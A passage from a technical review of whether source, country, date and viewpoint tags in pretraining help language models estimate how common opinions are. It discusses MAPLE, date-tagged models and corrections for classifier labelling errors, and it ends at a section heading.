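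People's opinions can also change a lot without changing the most common answer. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same survey questions in the same countries in different years. In Bangladesh, the share who thought army rule was "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but it was the most common answer both times. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gave the 1996 shares for 2018 would still count as correct if it were scored only on the most common answer. Among all the pairs of surveys in which opinion had shifted, 68.2% had the same most common answer in both years.

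WorldValuesBench uses the whole distribution, so its score comes closer to measuring opinion calibration. If the MAPLE results use the same 0-to-1 scale as Zhao and colleagues, whose threshold was 0.2, an improvement of 0.03 is fairly small. It corresponds to moving 3% of the answers from one end of the scale to the other, or 9% by one step on a four-point scale.

Tags may teach a model each country's most popular opinion but not how popular it is. The results could also differ because the two benchmarks cover different populations. GlobalOpinionQA covers countries, which the tags name. The published WorldValuesBench test covers groups defined partly by education and by urban or rural area, which no MAPLE tag describes. A model could predict the distribution of opinions in Kenya accurately and still do badly on this test. Scoring GlobalOpinionQA by both accuracy and distance would separate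 these explanations without any new training.

If tags improve only the modal answer, they would be of little use for estimating how common a view is across several countries. Suppose three countries of equal population have 55%, 55% and 10% support for a policy, so overall support is 40%. A model that assigned 100% to the majority view in each country would put overall support at 67%. Correct population weights would not fix this, because the error is in the estimate for each country.

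### Tags in training or tags in the prompt?

The opinion results compare a model that had tags in both training and inference with one that had tags in neither. Some of the 8.4-point gain could therefore come from simply telling the model at inference which country the question is about.

On the factual questions, the larger model's rate of correct switching rose from 0% to 24.13% when both kinds of tags were present. The prompt accounted for 21.36 points of that gain, and training with tags for the rest, about a ninth. If the gain on GlobalOpinionQA divided the same way, training would account for about 1 of the 8.4 points. There is no strong reason to expect the same division, because switching is a different measure and starts from zero by design.

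Some evidence suggests that training contributed more than this. Mukherjee and colleagues also added tags to the prompts of 20 models from other developers, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models' accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA changed by between −2.1 and +0.4 points. However, these models had different training data, and many may already be better than MAPLE at using any country information in the question.

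The same comparison makes the WorldValuesBench result look weaker. Adding tags changed the other models' distances by amounts ranging from an improvement of 0.04 to a worsening of 0.10. MAPLE's best improvement, 0.03, is within the range that changing the prompt can produce without tagged training.

The missing test is to give the untagged MAPLE model the same tagged opinion questions as its twin and compare the two, as the researchers did for facts. Until someone runs it, the 8.4 points are an upper estimate of what training with tags contributed in this comparison only if tags in the prompt wouldn't make the untagged model worse, and they did make several of the other models worse.

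### Closer to the right country, or to the middle of the map?

Mukherjee and colleagues also placed the models on a cultural map based on the World Values Survey. Such maps, including the Inglehart–Welzel map, summarise each country's survey answers as a point on two dimensions. The researchers asked the models to answer for particular countries and measured the distance from each model's point to the country's real one.

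Tags seemed to help a great deal. For 15 countries that were also in the training corpus, the average distance fell from 6.91 to 1.42 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.79 to 2.61 for the 3-billion-parameter model. This comparison also changes the training tags and inference tags together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

But the models were poor at distinguishing countries. The correct country was among the three countries closest to the model's point for only 3 of the 15 requested. If the candidates were those same 15, random guessing would also succeed about three times.

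These two results are compatible if the tagged models mostly moved towards the middle of the map. The untagged models' points lay far outside the region of real countries, so a model that always gave a point near the centre would be much closer to every country, even with no information about any of them. In a separate test on 107 countries, the average of each tagged model's points was within 0.75 units of the average country, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the result as steering in the right direction rather than recovering exact countries.

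A uniform guess has the same problem. A good check would compare the model's answer for Kenya with the survey results from Kenya and from each of the other 14 countries. If the tags convey something about Kenya, the answer should usually be closest to the Kenyan results.

Saha and colleagues point out that combining many questions into one measure, as a map does, can hide changes on individual questions. For example, a model that overstates religious belief and understates national pride could end up at the right point on the map because the two errors offset each other.

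### Web addresses and country labels

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five more 1-billion-parameter models with different combinations of tags to find out which tags matter most. The web address was the most effective single tag for predicting news text, and adding country or continent labels to it made little difference.

One reason is that an address often contains the country. About 43% of the addresses included a country code, usually in the domain, such as ".uk" or ".ie". Only 1.8% named a continent. An address also identifies the publication, which a country label can't do. This fits Fan and colleagues' earlier finding that detailed tags help most.

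For opinions, the main advantage of a web address over a country label could be that it identifies the publication. Two British newspapers with opposite politics have the same country label, so a model with only that label learns a blend of the two, while the address lets it learn them separately. None of the MAPLE tests checked this. The prompts for the factual questions used invented addresses, such as a fictional fact-checking site followed by a country code, so they tested whether the model could use a country cue, not whether it had learned a particular newspaper's views.

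Some of the address's advantage may also come from the copying described earlier, because MAPLE's tags include the path after the domain.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict an article's country of origin from the models' internal activations. The classifiers were right 89.5% of the time for the model given an address before the article, and 52.0% of the time for the untagged model. The comparison favors the tagged model, because its activations were taken at the end of the address, which often contained the answer, while the untagged model's were taken at the end of the headline.

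### Missing regions and wrong tags

Tags can help a model use the text in its training corpus, but they can't make up for missing coverage. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training models, with and without tags, on text from three of the four continents in their study. In both cases, leaving out any continent made the models worse at predicting news from that continent and from the world as a whole.

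Even the full corpus covers only 18 countries or territories, and the only European ones are the United Kingdom and Ireland. The model would never have seen a tag for Japan or Russia, both of which are in GlobalOpinionQA. All the articles are also in English. People who write for English-language newspapers in Bangladesh or Tanzania are presumably wealthier and more urban than the population, so a country tag would teach the model the opinions in those newspapers rather than those of the country.

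Accuracy also fell when the researchers gave the tagged models incorrect tags on 25% to 100% of the factual questions, and it fell further as the proportion rose. Models that received no tags were largely unaffected. Hiding only the country codes inside the addresses lowered accuracy much less, so the models were also using the rest of the address.

A developer would want this dependence if the tags are correct, but it also means that a wrong tag makes the answer wrong. If a system guesses a user's country from their internet connection and gets it wrong, it could report another country's opinions with no sign of the error.

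### When the tags are absent

Many people will ask a question without supplying a tag. Mukherjee and colleagues report how well a pair of 1-billion-parameter models with a slightly different architecture predict text without one. The figures are perplexities on 1,000 new articles, so lower is better.

| Training | Tested with tags | Tested without tags |
|---|---|---|
| With tags | 9.33 | 10.45 |
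| Without tags | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Of the four models, the tagged model has the lowest perplexity with tags and the highest without them. Without tags, its perplexity is about 5% higher than the untagged model's. The confidence intervals for these two perplexities overlap slightly, but both models predicted the same articles, so the difference is probably more certain than the overlap suggests.

This is probably because the tagged MAPLE models never trained on untagged articles. Gao and colleagues mostly avoided this problem with their untagged cooldown, after which the two perplexities were almost equal. A developer who wanted the benefit of MAPLE's tags in an ordinary chatbot would probably also need a cooldown, or a way to add a suitable tag to every question.

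Perplexity is an average over every word of a news article, and most of those words express no opinion, so a higher perplexity doesn't show which opinions the model gets wrong. But it does mean we shouldn't assume that a model's untagged answers about opinions are at least as accurate as before just because its tagged answers have improved.

### Learning which source to believe

A model can use a tag as a cue for whose text to imitate. It might also learn from tags whose statements to believe when it later answers a question with no tag. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) first described this effect in 2023.

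One experiment replaced the names of about 4,000 famous people with random aliases. The training text contained definitions, which linked an alias to a person ("xyz" is Cleopatra), and questions and answers, which gave facts about the alias (xyz was a queen). Each definition started with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that "abc" is Socrates when the questions and answers about abc described someone else.

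After training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this text, the researchers trained it only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. This time the definitions were true whichever tag they carried. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing any tag, the model answered better about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference from the first stage of training.

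The effect grew with the reliability of the tag. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions from the unreliable source. It relied more on the source than on whether a statement fitted the other evidence.

The differences were small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new aliases and tags, and they were larger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak version of the effect in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. But the effect mostly disappeared unless the person's name came at the end of the definition, and on one test the model learned more from a new tag than from the reliable one. The researchers have no full explanation for the effect and studied only artificial data. Nobody seems to have shown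 it with web addresses in ordinary pretraining.

They do cite a similar result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that models then answered questions about those documents better. A document counted as useful because the corpus contained many documents about its subject, rather than because it agreed with other text.

### Why reliability is different from prevalence

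Giving more weight to reliable sources makes sense for factual questions. If one forum is usually right about which streets are closed and another is usually wrong, a model should rely on the first, however many people post on the second. But when the question is how common an opinion is, a source's weight should depend on how many people share the views it contains.

In the earlier example of two forums, 80% of the cyclists and 30% of the shopkeepers supported car-free streets. Mixing their posts 60 to 40, as in the corpus, gave 60% support, while actual support among residents was 50%. If the model learns to give each cycling post three times the weight because that forum is more accurate about road closures, the weights become 180 to 40 and the model's answer rises to 71%. The weighting that improves its answers about road closures thus makes its estimate of residents' support less accurate.

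Training doesn't reward truth directly either. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a source counted as reliable if it helped the model predict other text, so a source that repeats a widespread misconception would also count as reliable. They warn that models could learn to trust conspiracy theories, or biases that dominate a society, if enough of the training data seems to support them. For opinions, this could cause flattening by giving extra weight to a majority that already writes most of the text.

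Measuring how well a model imitates each source might not reveal the problem. In the experiment, the model predicted definitions from both sources almost equally well during training, and the difference appeared only when it answered questions later. Researchers would have to test the model both with and without tags, because it could give accurate shares for each forum when the prompt includes the forum's tag and still lean towards the forum it treats as more reliable when there is no tag.

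Learned trust could help, however, when someone asks a model to estimate what share of people hold an opinion rather than to voice one. "What percentage of residents support car-free streets?" is a factual question, and a well-run poll is better evidence than a shopkeeper's guess about the neighbours. If a model had learned from tags that other documents tend to confirm a polling organisation's figures, it would be right to prefer them, even though the organisation publishes far fewer documents than the two forums.

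## What date tags could do about opinions that change

Source and country tags don't show when a document was written, and some opinions have changed a lot within a few decades. Gallup (2026), an American polling company, has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026.

### Averaging three decades of text

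Suppose that in every year, the share of text about same-sex marriage that supports it equals the share of the public that does. Then only the mixture of dates in the corpus can cause an error. An ideal learner trained without dates would estimate support as an average across periods, weighted by how much text comes from each. The text shares below are hypothetical.

| Period | Average support in polls | Equal text from each period | Mostly recent text |
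|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2005 | 35% | 33% of text | 10% of text |
| 2006–2015 | 48% | 33% of text | 30% of text |
| 2016–2026 | 67% | 33% of text | 60% of text |
| Model's answer | | 50% | 58% |

A model trained on equal amounts of old and recent text would describe the country as evenly divided, although supporters now outnumber opponents by two to one. Its estimate of support would be 15 percentage points too low. If most of the text were recent, the estimate would still be 7 points too low.

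An average can also be right by accident. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists how much of a sample of educational web pages comes from each two-year period between 2013 and 2024. Weighting the polls by those amounts gives 65%, which matches the 2026 figure only because support rose and then fell. The same answer would have been 6 points too low in 2022, so a match with one poll is weak evidence that a model is giving the figure for the right year.

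Poll results also depend on which questions come earlier in the survey. In May 2004, Gallup found 42% support when it asked the question after others about gay rights and relations. Four polls from the same year without those earlier questions found between 32% and 36%.

An ideal learner trained with dates could keep the years separate and give 27% for 1996 and 71% for 2022. If the question doesn't include a date, its answer is again a weighted average, this time over years instead of sources. The wording of the question affects the weights. Until the mid-2000s, the poll asked about "marriages between homosexuals", a phrase that would presumably shift the weights toward earlier years, when support was lower.

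### Which year a model assumes

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year that models treat as the present in two ways. The first was to give a model openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and compare the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future. The second was to ask the model directly what year it is, using ten different prompts.

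Across 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was one or two years earlier than the cutoff year in eight models and later in only one. A short lag can still matter when opinion moves quickly. Measured support for same-sex marriage rose from 44% in May 2010 to 53% in May 2011, though some of that jump is probably sampling error.

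The two measures behaved very differently during the training of OLMo 2, an open model with a 2023 cutoff.

| Stage | Year from verb tense (1B / 7B) | Year stated when asked (1B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 2021 / 2022 | 2015 / 2016 |
| Second stage of pretraining | 2023 / 2024 | 2011 / 2016 |
| After instruction training | Little change | 2023 / 2023 |

The second stage used a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. When the researchers counted how often each year appeared with each tense in the data, the counts also shifted toward later years, so the change in data probably moved the implied year. The stated year became consistent only with instruction training. Before that, the ten prompts produced a wide range of years, especially in the 1-billion-parameter model.

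Telling a model the date affects the year it states more reliably than the verb tenses it uses. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained the smaller model with the current year in its instructions, then gave it 351 different years. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses fit that year only 1.7% of the time. In newer models from the Gemma and Qwen families, verb tenses fit for at most 53.3% of the years.

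Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's opinions follow the year stated in its prompt or behave more like its verb tense. Models learn both from huge amounts of pretraining text, so adding "It is 2026" to a prompt may not be enough to change them. A model could also treat 2023 as the present while repeating opinions from 2010. An older method, which looks for the date whose text a model predicts best, dated Llama 3.1-8B to May 2019, while the model's verb tense dated it to 2022.

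A model may not use a year named in the question. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) removed the year from factual questions that six models had answered correctly. The models still got more than half of them right, so a correct answer to a dated question often doesn't depend on the date.

### Putting the year in front of the text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) described the averaging problem for facts in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. A model trained on some texts in which LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others in which he plays for the Lakers may end up with low confidence in both. The researchers continued training T5, a model that fills in missing words, on news from 2010 to 2018. For one version, they put a tag such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. They tested the model on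 facts that change, such as who coaches a team, and scored how much its words overlapped with the correct answer.

| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All years, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years, with the year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The undated model often gave whichever answer was most prominent over the whole period. Asked who led the British government in 2011, it answered Theresa May, while the dated model correctly answered David Cameron. The overall gain was small, though, and the smallest model tested didn't benefit.

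These facts usually have one right answer at a time. A model can learn that Cameron was prime minister in 2011 from a few clear sentences. But to learn that support for same-sex marriage was about 50% in 2012, it needs either a poll report or a representative collection of opinions from that year. The improvement on facts is therefore only indirect evidence about opinions.

The gain for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that hadn't changed, because none of the models could predict the ones that had. Models would have the same problem with opinions, because date tags contain no information about a trend that reverses after the training text ends. If a model trained up to 2022 continued the trend from 61% in 2016 to 71% in 2022, it would predict about 78% for 2026, which is 13 points too high. If it repeated the 2022 figure, its prediction would be only 6 points too high.

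### Separate models for separate periods

TiMoE divides the training text into six two-year periods and trains a small model, called an expert, on each. When someone asks about a particular year, the system excludes every expert trained on later text and takes a weighted average of the other experts' predictions. The weights can be equal, or a small network can learn to set them based on the input.

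Faro and colleagues tested this on 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change. The versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models of comparable or larger size that were given the year in the question. But general ability was lower. The best version of TiMoE averaged 0.496 on eight standard tests, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text.

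Combining experts could bring back the averaging problem for opinions. If each expert had perfectly learned the average support for same-sex marriage in its period, a version that weights experts equally would average support from 2013 to 2022 and give about 63% for 2022, when the real figure was 71%. Including earlier experts helps with stable facts but makes the system lag behind an opinion that is gaining support. Faro and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the expert for the year in question, which would avoid the lag. But each expert learns from less text, which is a problem for opinions people rarely write about.

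### Models that stop at a fixed year

Another approach is to train only on text from before a certain date. The largest such models include talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff and tested it on 2,344 historical events.

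A cutoff date keeps later opinions out of the training data, but it doesn't separate the earlier ones by period. A model trained on everything written before 1930 could mix the opinions of the 1920s with those of the 1870s unless something in the prompt distinguishes them.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can represent particular perspectives from between 1831 and 1930. One of its 866 questions asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would judge Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. The model should give the historian's real answer a higher probability than alternatives such as a colonial report or modern writing. On questions that call for a passage in a specified voice, talkie-1930 gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, versus 13.6% for a version of talkie trained on web text. Commercial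 models were better when they had to write the answers themselves.

Training on text from the period therefore seems to help a model recognise how people wrote and argued. But a model could imitate the nationalist and the colonial official perfectly without being able to estimate how many people agreed with each. Underwood and colleagues also caution that the written record is a biased sample of the past.

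### Tests against dated surveys

No published experiment seems to have compared a model pretrained with date tags against opinion polls from different years. The closest test of a model with a historical cutoff is in *Time Machine Experiments* by Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026). They turned old poll questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paying job when her husband can support her, and sampled 25 judgments from talkie-1930 for each sentence.

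The model's usual judgment fell on the same side as the public's on five of eight Gallup questions. Coin flips would match at least that many 36% of the time. Gallup first ran the polls between 1936 and 1969, after the model's text ends, in some cases by decades. Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence about the model's voice rather than as a test against opinion in its own era. They compared only which side was more common, not the share of answers on each side.

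The evidence that a model can track changing opinion is better when the model learns from the surveys themselves. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans their opinions since 1972. A language model turned each question into numbers, and a smaller network learned to combine these with numbers representing the respondent and the year to predict whether that person would agree. Kim and Lee then used survey weights to turn the predictions into an estimate of the share of Americans who would agree.

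The system did well at estimating answers for years when the survey hadn't asked a question, including one about same-sex marriage, and Kim and Lee checked some of these estimates against other organisations' polls. It did only modestly well on questions the survey had never asked. It learned about each year from survey answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the same thing from dated web pages.

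Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by pretraining two models on the same text, one with dates and one without, and asking both the same poll question for each year since 1996. The prompts for both models should include the year, as in the MAPLE comparison of facts, so that any difference comes from training. They could then check whether the dated model reproduces both the 44-point rise and the later fall.

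### Old opinions with new dates

The date on a document isn't always the date of the opinions in it. In the news collection that Dhingra and colleagues used, only about 3.9% of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mentioned the year of publication. For the rest, the publication date was an approximate guide to the time being discussed, because articles also discuss the past and the future.

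A web page's date tag can also be years later than its text. Faro and colleagues dated each page by when a program collected it, because this guarantees that no later text gets in. But a page collected in 2022 could contain a blog post from 2004. Support for same-sex marriage was 42% in 2004 and 71% in 2022. If 20% of the pages dated 2022 were really from 2004 and the rest were from 2022, the model would learn 65% for 2022 instead of 71%.

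Quotations can cause the same error. An article from 2022 might quote a politician's speech from 1996 at length, and the tag would date the speech to 2022. A second tag for when someone first expressed the opinion would help, but developers would have to work out that date for each passage. Developers who remove duplicates also have to choose which date to keep, because copies of a text may have different dates. The earliest date is probably best for showing when people held a view, although a repost can also mean that someone still holds it.

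### Changed minds or changed writers

Even with perfect dates, a model could mistake a change in who is writing for a change in public opinion. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats was 87% in both years. The table applies these figures to an imaginary forum where only Democrats and Republicans write, all equally often.

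| | 2022 | 2026, if Republicans' opinions change | 2026, if more Republicans join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' share of writers | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Support among Democrats | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Support among Republicans | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Support in the forum's text | 71% | 62% | 62% |

A model trained with only date tags would learn that support fell from 71% to 62% in both cases. But in the last column, neither party's opinion has changed. If the country still had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, national support would still be 71%, and the model would be wrong that it fell.

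Changes in a population's make-up do alter how common an opinion is. In May 2026, support was 78% among adults under 35 and 52% among those aged 55 or over. If these differences persist as younger people replace older ones, national support will rise without anyone changing their mind, and a calibrated model's estimate should rise too. To distinguish this from younger people posting more, researchers would need the writers' ages as well as the dates, and would have to compare those ages with the population's.

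## Tagging documents by viewpoint

Source and date tags record facts that don't depend on a document's wording. The same sentence in favour of car-free streets could appear on the cycling forum or the shopkeepers' forum, in 2004 or in 2022. Developers usually have to infer a viewpoint tag, such as "left-leaning" or "supports car-free streets", from the text, because few authors state their politics in a form that a program can collect. An inferred tag can be wrong, and it can reveal the opinion whose frequency the model is supposed to learn.

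### Why viewpoint tags can't teach prevalence

Suppose that 60% of the relevant documents support car-free streets and 40% oppose them, and that a developer tags every document correctly. The overall share of support is then

P(support) = 100% × P(tag "supports") + 0% × P(tag "opposes")

A model can learn perfectly that 100% of documents tagged as supporting car-free streets support them and that 0% of those tagged as opposing them do. But it would learn the same percentages from a corpus in which only 6% of all documents supported car-free streets. Only the frequencies of the tags show how common the view is, and models like CTRL and MeCo don't learn to predict their tags. Even if they did, they would learn only the view's share of the corpus, which a model can also learn from untagged text.

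The problem applies to any tag that a program works out from the text alone. If the text *x* determines the tag *s*, then for every text with that tag

p(*x* | *s*) = p(*x*) / p(*s*)

Conditioning on a viewpoint tag therefore selects the documents with that tag and scales up their probabilities. The tag adds no information beyond the text, whereas a forum tag can, because the same words could have come from more than one forum.

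Broad labels such as "left-leaning" are also partly circular. Ceron and colleagues' classifier instructions list "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning terms, and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning ones. That is reasonable for sorting documents, but if a developer used the labels as tags and then asked the model what left-leaning writers think about abortion, part of the answer would come from the instructions.

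*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how chatbots' political answers change with biographical details about the user. Stated ideology had the largest effect in every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, its effect size was 0.176 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.102 for GPT-6 Luna, while no other attribute exceeded 0.007 for either. The ideology labels described users rather than training documents, but the result suggests that a viewpoint tag could easily dominate an answer.

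Developers could still use viewpoint tags to reproduce a known distribution of opinions. If a survey has found that residents split 50/30/20 among three opinions, a developer could choose the tag at random in those proportions before each answer. A model that followed its tags would then express each opinion as often as residents hold it. This could help a researcher who wants simulated residents to explain their reasons, but it wouldn't help anyone find out how many residents hold each view, because the proportions came from the survey.

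How circular a tag is depends on where the developer gets it.

| Origin of the tag | Does it depend on the document's wording? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known outlet or community | No | Covers only writers whose group is known |
| Classifier that reads the text | Yes | Circularity and classification errors |
| Features learned by another model | Yes | Circularity, and features that are hard to interpret |

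### Known outlets and communities

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, used news outlets to predict the opinions of their audiences. They trained a separate model for each outlet instead of one model with tags, but the idea is similar. They started with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on one week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. Each weekly collection averaged about 384 articles.

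They then turned questions from Pew surveys in the spring of 2020 into sentences with a gap. One sentence, for example, was about whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The score for an answer was

score = probability after training on the outlet / probability in the original BERT

with the probabilities of synonyms such as "required" added to the top line. Finally, they compared the scores with the share of each outlet's main audience that had chosen each answer.

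| Model | Correlation with survey shares |
|---|---|
| BERT without the news articles | 0.27 |
| Simple word-sequence model with the articles | 0.24 |
| BERT with the articles, no synonyms | 0.19 |
| BERT with the articles and synonyms | 0.46 |

The best correlation, 0.46, has a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.55. It shows that a week of an outlet's articles contains some information about what its audience thinks. But it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and without synonyms the extra training seemed to make the match worse. The 256 data points are also not fully independent, because each question contributes two opposing answers. If 62% of an audience says "necessary", nearly everyone else says "unnecessary".

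A score of 3 means that an answer became three times as probable, so the scores don't give the percentage of people who would choose each answer either. To predict those percentages, Chu and colleagues fitted a regression to the survey results, so the calibration came from the surveys. The regression still had an error of 0.235 on shares that run from 0 to 1.

The method worked much less well for consumer confidence, where the overall correlation was only 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the wider economy had been doing, but about −0.27 for questions about people's own recent finances. This makes sense, because a newspaper contains a lot about the national economy and very little about any particular reader's finances. An outlet tag can only help with opinions related to what the outlet publishes.

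A community tag is more direct, since the people who write the text are the ones whose opinions the researcher wants. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. Users were labeled by whom they followed and not by what they tweeted, so the labeling wasn't circular. Democrats had to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and Republicans had to follow at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

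The researchers generated 1,000 statements from each model about each of 30 public figures and groups, such as Joe Biden and labor unions. They rated the statements with a sentiment classifier and used the model with the higher average rating to predict which party's voters liked the person or group more. The best version was right 97.3% of the time. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right 70% of the time, and measuring the sentiment of real tweets that contained the name (or the surname, for people) was right 93.3% of the time.

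This is good evidence that a model can learn which of two communities is more favourable to something, but not that it can learn how common each view is. The researchers had about 7.6 million Democratic tweets and 4.8 million Republican ones, and they discarded Democratic tweets until the numbers were equal. This made the comparison between the two models fair, but it also removed any information about how common each community was, even on Twitter.

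### Classifiers that read the text

Most documents don't come from a known political community, so tagging a whole corpus requires a more general method. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, Rallio (2023) proposed using a classifier to write descriptive tags and a short synopsis for every training document. The proposal came from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open AI datasets. LAION released a labelling model that reads about 2,000 words of a document's body, along with three language models it trained further on the resulting tags. Two were trained on about 2 million tagged examples each, and the third on about 600,000.

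The main argument for the proposal is transparency. Developers usually keep their post-training instructions and reward models private, so outsiders can't easily tell why a chatbot answers a political question as it does. Anyone can read a tag such as "conservative opinion" and dispute whether it fits the document. Users could also choose the tags themselves. Rallio gives a toy example in which different labels make the same model act as a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, but reports no measurements of opinions.

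The synopsis would be a particular problem for opinion calibration. If it reads "a shopkeeper argues against car-free streets", it gives the model the view before the first sentence. Long web addresses create the same copying problem, but a synopsis would make it worse because it is meant to summarise the text.

Readable tags can also be misleading. CTRL has a code called "Opinion", but *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces it to a single Reddit forum where people post views for others to challenge. Someone who used that code to sample public opinion would get the views of people who post on that forum. Transparency therefore requires publishing which documents received each tag as well as the tag's name.

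### How unequal errors change the shares

A classifier can distort opinion shares even if it has no overall tendency to favour one side. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 human-labelled news articles. Its recall was 59% for left-leaning articles, 75% for right-leaning ones and 86% for neutral ones.

The diagonal of the table below shows those recalls. The other percentages are hypothetical, but they fit the precision the researchers report (the share of articles with each label that really belong to that class).

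| True leaning | Labelled left | Labelled neutral | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | **59%** | 37% | 4% |
| Neutral | 8% | **86%** | 6% |
| Right | 8% | 17% | **75%** |

Now suppose a collection of political articles is really 40% left-leaning, 20% neutral and 40% right-leaning. The share that the classifier labels left is

0.40 × 59% + 0.20 × 8% + 0.40 × 8% = 28.4%

The same calculation gives 38.8% neutral and 32.8% right. The left and right are equally common, but the right appears to lead by more than four points. The neutral share has almost doubled.

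The neutral label is also often wrong. Of the articles that carry it, 38% lean left, 18% lean right and only 44% are neutral. A model trained with these labels as tags would learn to treat a lot of left-leaning text as neutral. This category is worth checking closely because language models used as labellers can over- or underuse a class defined mostly by what it excludes, unless the instructions say exactly when to assign it (*When F1 Is Not Enough*, 2026).

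If the error rates are known, the shares can be corrected. For one class, the formula is

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, 8% of the articles that don't lean left get the left label. The corrected share is therefore (28.4% − 8%) / (59% − 8%) = 40%, which is the true share. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this formula to correct a classifier's political labels.

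Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a version for any number of classes. If **M** is the matrix of error rates, with a column for each true class and a row for each label, then

observed shares = **M** × true shares, so true shares = **M**⁻¹ × observed shares

In the example, this gives back 40/20/40.

The correction can be large, especially for uncommon categories. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), adjusting labels on British police logs lowered the estimated share of incidents with some evidence of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share for homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. If the same holds for opinion labels, a raw count could make a rare view look three times as common as it is.

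### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that documents with the same true label are misclassified at the same rates in the corpus as in the test set. Lee and colleagues show that if this holds, the correction stays unbiased when the classes become more or less common. Corrections based on precision don't, because precision depends on how common each class is. In the example, 83% of articles labelled left really lean left. If only 4% of a corpus leaned left and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would fall to 24%.

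The error rates measured on news don't apply to a whole web corpus. The classifier labelled 14% of neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. If it made the same errors on Dolma 3, it would label at least 14% of documents that way even if none had a political leaning, but it labelled only about 6%. With an 8% false-positive rate, the formula would put the left-leaning share of Dolma 3 below zero.

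This is probably because most neutral web pages are about topics like recipes or software, which makes them much easier to recognise as neutral than a balanced article about Congress. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same kind of correction for a different task, sets the estimate to zero whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate. That avoids a negative estimate, but a zero for a rare opinion could just mean that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of text.

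Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on 145 politically leaning documents from a web corpus. It did better there, finding 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. But the test included no neutral documents, so it can't provide the false-positive rate needed for the correction.

To get all the error rates, researchers would have to label a random sample of the corpus by hand. If about 6% of documents have a political leaning, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 60 such documents. Perhaps 38 of those would lean left, so the estimate of recall for left-leaning documents would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. People also disagree about the correct labels. When two annotators judged documents' stances on eight policies, their agreement ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection, on a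 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the totals. It can show that 40% of articles lean left when 28.4% have the label, but it doesn't identify which articles labelled neutral actually lean left, so the model would still train on the wrong tags.

### Features learned by another model

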